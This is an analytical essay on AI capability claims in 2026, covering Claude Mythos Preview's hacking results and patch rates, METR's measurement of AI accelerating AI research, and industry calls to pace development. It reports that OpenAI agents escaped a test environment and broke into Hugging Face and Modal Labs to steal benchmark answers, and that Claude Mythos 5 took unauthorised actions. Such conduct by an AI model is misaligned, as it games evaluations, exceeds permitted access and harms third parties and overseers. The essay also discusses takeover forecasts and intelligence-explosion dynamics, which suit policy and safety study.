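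Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws also differ in how easily the results can be checked. An exploit either works or doesn't, so a computer can score thousands of attempts. A reported flaw needs more judgement, because many real bugs are harmless, unreachable or already known. A fix is hardest to check, since it has to close every route to the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on. Then the maintainer has to accept it and users have to install it. Anthropic could therefore be right about exploits while exaggerating how much its model helped find flaws, or how soon software would be safer.

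Anthropic said the exploits worried it most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop them as one of the company's main reasons for restricting the release.

### Did it get much better at exploiting flaws?

In Anthropic's own test, its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. It succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

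The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, provided the first detailed outside check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

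AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged about 22 steps, as the earlier version of Mythos Preview had. With only ten attempts, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times, so the difference between three and six successes is weak evidence by itself.

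The simulated networks also had no one defending them, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. That matters a great deal for an attacker who fails most of the time. If each attempt has a 30% chance and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%.

If the first failure alerts a security team, the chance may stay close to 30%. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that it was not yet known whether it could attack well-defended ones. That uncertainty has narrowed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company, that summer.

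In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line predicts for a model released seven months later (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval, 1 to 5 months).

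Epoch's researchers also worked out why some people had found the two models equally good. Some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one the Glasswing partners received in April. Others used older tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

AISI's measurements fit the idea of a jump. In February the institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new pace or a single leap. At 4.7 months per doubling, being seven months ahead would mean handling tasks nearly three times as long. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, gives a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic had become able to build larger models again. That may be true, but the model can break into networks either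 way.

### Did it get much better at finding them?

Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This rise doesn't show how much the model contributed, because the partners had just received up to $100 million in free usage, and an organisation that suddenly spends far more on searching will find more flaws even with the same model. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to give an older model the same budget, and nobody had published such a test.

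There are signs that older models would have done well at finding flaws too. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, because someone has already pointed the model to the right code. A better test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real but minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. It thought the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

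Even that judgement now looks less reliable. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers on the findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers know better than contractors how people use their software, although they may have reasons to play down its flaws. There may still be "thousands" of serious flaws, but Anthropic's count was probably too high.

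### How many flaws got fixed?

Anthropic keeps a public tally of the flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview, find in open-source software. The figures below are as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
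| Marked "fixed" in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

Garrity used the last row for VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the ledger lists individual findings, and that after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity found 217 marked fixed and 4,866 reported but not marked fixed. That is a fix rate of about 4%. Garrity also complained that only 15 fixes had been added in two months.

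Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts any patch that maintainers release after receiving a report, which puts the rate at 12%. By that count, fixes rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same two months, so patching had not stalled. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and patched in their own products. Those could be a large share, since Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Garrity's arithmetic is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one in his headline.

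His complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to answer. The outside firms reviewed about 900 findings a month in the project's first seven months. At that pace, they would need more than two and a half years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic has sent thousands of findings to maintainers without this review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. Curl received 45 reports this way. Of the 34 that Stenberg published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

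Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings the outside firms reviewed are real. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), these include duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of reports worth acting on, which is what a maintainer with a full inbox cares about.

AI could also write the fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes and left others open, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The test covered only six difficult flaws, so it is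 weak evidence about the average flaw, and it did not include Mythos Preview. But the result fits the pattern in Anthropic's figures, which is that finding flaws has become easier much faster than fixing them has.

### Are attackers using the flaws?

By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 publicly recorded software flaws for the year, against about 48,000 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic is listed as the finder of only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%, so the increase comes from many people using many tools. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

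Because the total has doubled, a steady 1.4% share would mean that the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, with about 670 from 2025 and about 1,400 from 2026. People often cite the steady share as reassurance. These estimates are unreliable, however, because the total grew partly for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, warns against dividing one figure by the other, since more organisations may now file records of flaws.

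Counting the exploited flaws directly avoids this problem. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a report for The Record, gives figures from Google's threat researchers, who use a narrower definition than VulnCheck. They counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has risen by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that vendors have already announced, and think AI may be helping them. Attackers seem to have gained something from AI, but far less than the most alarming readings of April's announcement suggested.

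Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But Project Glasswing was supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them, so its success would also produce a low number. The same ambiguity affects any withheld model, because if nothing bad happens, the precaution may have worked or the danger may never have existed.

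### The release in June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards sent high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to the website mythos.one. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, which lifts some of those safeguards for trusted partners and is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

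When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview as too dangerous in April, it wrote that it wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards. It had one on sale with safeguards by June. Sceptics could see the quick release as proof that the danger was invented, but it is consistent with the plan Anthropic had announced. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in 2019 without such safeguards, so the lack of harm that followed was evidence about the model itself. The public has never had unrestricted use of Fable 5, so an uneventful summer is as much evidence about the safeguards as about the model.

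The timing undercuts the idea that the delay gave defenders a substantial head start. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, according to a post on Openwall (2026), a site for security researchers. So most of the flaws were still there when the model was released in June, and the main protection came from the safeguards. By then, OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.5, which nearly matched the early version of Mythos Preview, and no disaster had followed.

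Anthropic had paused the release of one model and kept training others. This is some encouragement to people who want a longer or wider pause, because a leading company gave up sales for safety and survived. But the pause lasted only nine weeks, which was too short for maintainers to fix most of what the model had found, and a competitor had most of the same abilities before it ended. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat such models as an urgent national security risk and not leave the matter to the companies.

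Anthropic's claims about exploitation held up best, and they were its main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic was less convincing about how much better the model was at finding flaws, and it overrated the severity of many of them. Calling the whole announcement hype therefore overlooks the exploitation claims, which mattered most for safety.

### Rumours of broken encryption

A second scare began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments and companies are moving to methods that should resist one. Many of these methods rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where certain problems seem too hard for any computer to solve. People soon began talking about an "encryption-breaking"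 discovery.

Only one of the four papers describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. A typical running time of this kind is *n*<sup>log n</sup>, which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2<sup>n</sup>. If *n* is 1,000 and the logarithm is in base 2, the exponential is about 10<sup>301</sup> steps and the quasi-polynomial about 10<sup>30</sup>. This is an enormous theoretical improvement, but a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 30 trillion years to complete even the smaller number. The numbers for real systems differ, but this example shows how a result can be a breakthrough in mathematics without making the encryption that protects bank accounts breakable in practice.

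The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for the new kind of encryption and digital signatures. The group expects researchers to improve the attack, but advised everyone to continue the move to the new methods. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

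The rumours were therefore wrong about the encryption people are adopting, although they were based on real mathematics, and Lean had checked the proofs. That week, American officials urged a faster switch to the new methods because of other discoveries about encryption already in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that those discoveries are separate from Anthropic's work. Nobody has published them, so outside cryptographers can't yet check them as they checked the four papers.

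## The claim that AI is speeding up AI research

The claim that AI is speeding up AI research matters more to the case for stopping AI developers than any other capability claim. Most forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend, and if AI is now doing part of the research, that trend understates what will come next. Cryptographers could read Anthropic's papers on lattices, but outsiders can see much less of how the company uses its models to build better ones.

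Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away at the old pace. If the pace doubles, the ability arrives in two years. If the pace doubles again after the first year, it arrives in eighteen months, because the first year brings two years' worth of progress and the next six months bring two more. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law would be in time only at the old pace.

### OpenAI's two targets

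In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He admitted that the company might totally fail. Neither target came with a test that outsiders could run, so OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built the research intern. That would meet its target on time, though we have only the company's word for it. The announcement is plausible, because an intern carries out work that someone else has chosen and will check, and agents were already doing that for millions of programmers. The expert reviewers who rejected AI-written papers were judging whether an agent can take a research project from the question to the conclusion, which is harder. An automated researcher would have to do that, so the rejections are relevant to the 2028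 target but don't refute the September announcement.

Amodei expects this sooner. In January 2026 he estimated that an AI that builds its own successor was one to two years away, which means January 2028 at the latest.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

AI research includes writing code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Amdahl's law applies here too, so the share of this work that AI can speed up matters more than how much faster it makes that share. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest no faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 4.8 times, and making it instant raises it to 5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9.

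In a note on METR's site (2026), Thomas Kwa uses the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge to roughly estimate how much faster the company's research as a whole has become. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work that AI could not speed up, the amount of code could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so coding can't depend that strictly on other work. Kwa therefore also tries Cobb-Douglas, a standard economic formula in which more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. With coding and other work given equal weight, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Every formula Kwa tried gave more than 2.

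The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. One commenter on Kwa's note said it can be worth less because a team can now try out more product ideas in code, and more easily, but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The note is better evidence against a strict bottleneck than for any particular speed-up.

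### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

A company can do research three times as fast without setting off a runaway process, which requires each improvement to make the next one arrive sooner. A better AI does more research in the same time, but the next improvement also takes more work because researchers find the easy ones first.

A model's efficiency doubles when it can do the same work with half the computing power. The company can then run twice as much AI research on the chips it already has. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the one before, and the AI does that work twice as fast. If *r* is exactly 1, the work also doubles each time, so the doublings come at a constant interval. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that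 the number of chips stays fixed and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Value of *r* | Work compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

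A high *r* does not by itself make progress accelerate. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that chip makers needed 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Research effort had therefore doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so *r* was around 5. Chips still improved at a steady pace because they did not design their successors, so companies had to hire people to do it.

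*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) gives a central estimate for *r* of about 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range runs from rapid runaway growth to growth that soon fades. At 1.2, each interval is only 11% shorter than the last.

Computing power adds a limit that the table leaves out. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a hundred thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. If labour and computing power count equally in the Cobb-Douglas formula, ten times the labour on the same chips gives only √10, or about 3.2, times the progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. One reasonable model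 of the data implied that the replacement is easy, and another that it is barely possible. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automation packs many years of progress into months, but trusting those models requires assuming an answer to this unsettled question.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from inside Anthropic, where METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access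 to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

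The unreleased models make a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule that out. But when METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

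METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. How much AI has added also depends on the size of the acceleration. An 80% share would be about a quarter of the old pace if the true pace is now 1.3 times the old one, but 1.6 times the old pace if it is now 3 times.

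People still direct the work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense of an AI building its own successor, has therefore not begun at Anthropic, though it has in the looser sense that Amodei uses.

Redactions make these conclusions hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz thinks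 METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

Some press coverage was less careful than METR. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It exaggerates METR's finding by leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

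### From a doubling to a forecast

Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Capabilities grow because companies find better algorithms and because they use more computing power for training. Growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because AI may not be responsible for all of it.
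2. Researchers need both labour and computing power to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, maybe 10 times the old amount.

Cotra calls this figure very uncertain and compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but their reports are weak evidence for the figure because METR's own studies have repeatedly found that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

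The tenfold figure also depends heavily on step 2. If labour counted for 70% of algorithmic progress and computing power for 30%, a 2.5-fold gain would require only about 3.7 times as much labour as before. And researchers cannot work ten times as fast unless AI speeds up at least 90% of what they do, because the rest would still take as long as it does now. That is a demanding requirement, since AI systems still contribute little by themselves to the most important parts of training.

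Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's headline figure cannot establish that the acceleration compounds, because it compares only two periods. It can show that the pace has risen, but a single jump to a new, steady pace would produce the same figure. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

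People who read the same report have made very different forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The evidence for a doubling is good enough that planners should take it seriously, but the shortest of these forecasts depend on compounding, for which the evidence is much weaker.

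### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company crosses it when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress at the old pace in a single year, provided that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the change and that the trend seems likely to produce even more acceleration if it continues. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

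In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. It gave METR a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

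The public statement was true of the actual figure, 1.97, but would have been equally true of 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not.

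Anthropic was playing the acceleration down, which doesn't fit the expectation that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do. The company had a reason to stay below the line, since its policy ties plans for more monitoring, security research and testing to crossing it. It was also running out of ways to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" but with less conviction than before, because its best tests had saturated.

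### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic next addressed the threshold in a registration statement, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how one paragraph changed after the first filing on 26 October 2026. In that filing, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

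The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about a trend. There is a good reason to let expectations count, since benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them and a company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation, and Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expects or give a date.

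Lying in a registration statement is legally riskier than lying in a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false or misleading statement in it that matters to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But the SEC does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to claim otherwise.

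Anthropic also writes in the filing that AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". Because this claim is about the present, shareholders could use internal records to challenge it in court. An expectation is harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about registration statements, that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The filing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic expects its research to speed up this much, but weak evidence that it will.

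Liability can encourage a company to announce a risk that may never materialise, since investors are more likely to sue over a risk it left out. The acceleration is also a selling point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Because both incentives encourage Anthropic to announce the threshold, METR's measurements are more convincing than the filing. The law protects only the people who buy the shares, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the document about the risks to everyone else.

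### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that gave it access to their models. During this period, one member of the assessment team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed all this itself, and admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

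These ties are less worrying because METR's findings have often been unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's November review of Anthropic's August report was also critical.

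METR's staff may have the opposite bias and be inclined to find dangers from AI, since METR exists to study them. Both of its criticisms held that Anthropic had taken the acceleration too lightly. But a finding is less suspect when it surprises the people who made it, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has published his own forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

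METR's honesty and surprise can't make up for the access it lacked, though. Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, and an evaluator with no ties to the industry would have faced the same limits. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, which would show the full evidence to people whose access Anthropic doesn't control.

### An old idea and its missing details

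Newport regards recursive self-improvement as an old trope whose believers avoid technical detail. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person would be able to design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good did not explain how the machine would do this, how much computing power it would need or whether each improvement would be harder than the last. For decades, most people who repeated the argument did not explain these things either.

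The complaint was fair then but is less fair now. Economists have turned the argument into equations with measurable quantities, such as *r*, and METR has compared internal benchmark scores before and after AI began to help with the research. These measurements could have come out differently. An unchanged pace at Anthropic while AI wrote most of its code would have been good evidence against the whole idea.

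The details exist, but Anthropic has kept most of the important ones secret, so part of Newport's complaint still holds in a different form. A sceptic can reasonably refuse to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but can't conclude that nothing is happening, since the public figures already point to some acceleration.

### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

A harder objection is that METR measured well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer, like most benchmark questions. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, notice when a strange result matters, and abandon projects that will not work. METR warns that it is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader real-world abilities. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes them less useful for distinguishing strong models.

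The benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how fast the models are improving at research judgement. Slower improvement in judgement would limit the acceleration but not stop it. If judgement takes up 20% of researchers' time and AI never helps with it, research can still go up to five times as fast. A company can also replace some judgement with more experiments. If each experiment takes little compute, researchers with enough chips can try all ten ideas instead of guessing which is best.

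Much of the work of making models more capable is easy to check. For example, researchers can test whether a new algorithm reaches the same score with less computing power. Alignment research offers fewer such tests, so AI could speed up capability work much more than safety work. The gap between them would then widen even if Anthropic spent the same amount on each.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. That division is relevant to any proposal to limit self-improvement, and to whether a slower pace would give safety research time to catch up.

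## The 2026 calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

While METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, people at Anthropic and its rivals were calling for slower development. More than 1,200 AI workers signed a petition in July 2026, Amodei published a plan in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model in November. Some critics dismissed these moves as a sales pitch, and others complained that the companies were barely slowing down. But there were now actions to examine as well as statements, so outsiders could ask what the companies had given up.

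### The Hugging Face attack and the July petition

On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Inquirer (2026) reported.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and the cloud computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they got into Hugging Face's production systems to steal the answers. Two models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Hugging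 Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI linked it to the test.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. OpenAI shut down the prototype, and Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause its training. Some outside experts told Nolan that the attack may have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

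The petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

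Company leaders supported the petition along with their staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The attack probably changed some minds, but the petition was also easier to sign because it required nothing of the signatories' employers.

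The companies also had a commercial reason to want clear rules. In the two months before the petition, the Trump administration had restricted new models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway may prefer rules it can plan around.

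### September: two warnings and a plan

The blogger Rod Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Jacob Coxon resigned from a research job at Anthropic in early September, warning that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10%. Resigning from a company that is about to list its shares is a bigger sacrifice than signing a petition, so Coxon's warning is good evidence of sincerity, though not of the danger.

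Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He writes that the idea of a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models provide endless material for alignment research, and he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

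The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, roughly like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

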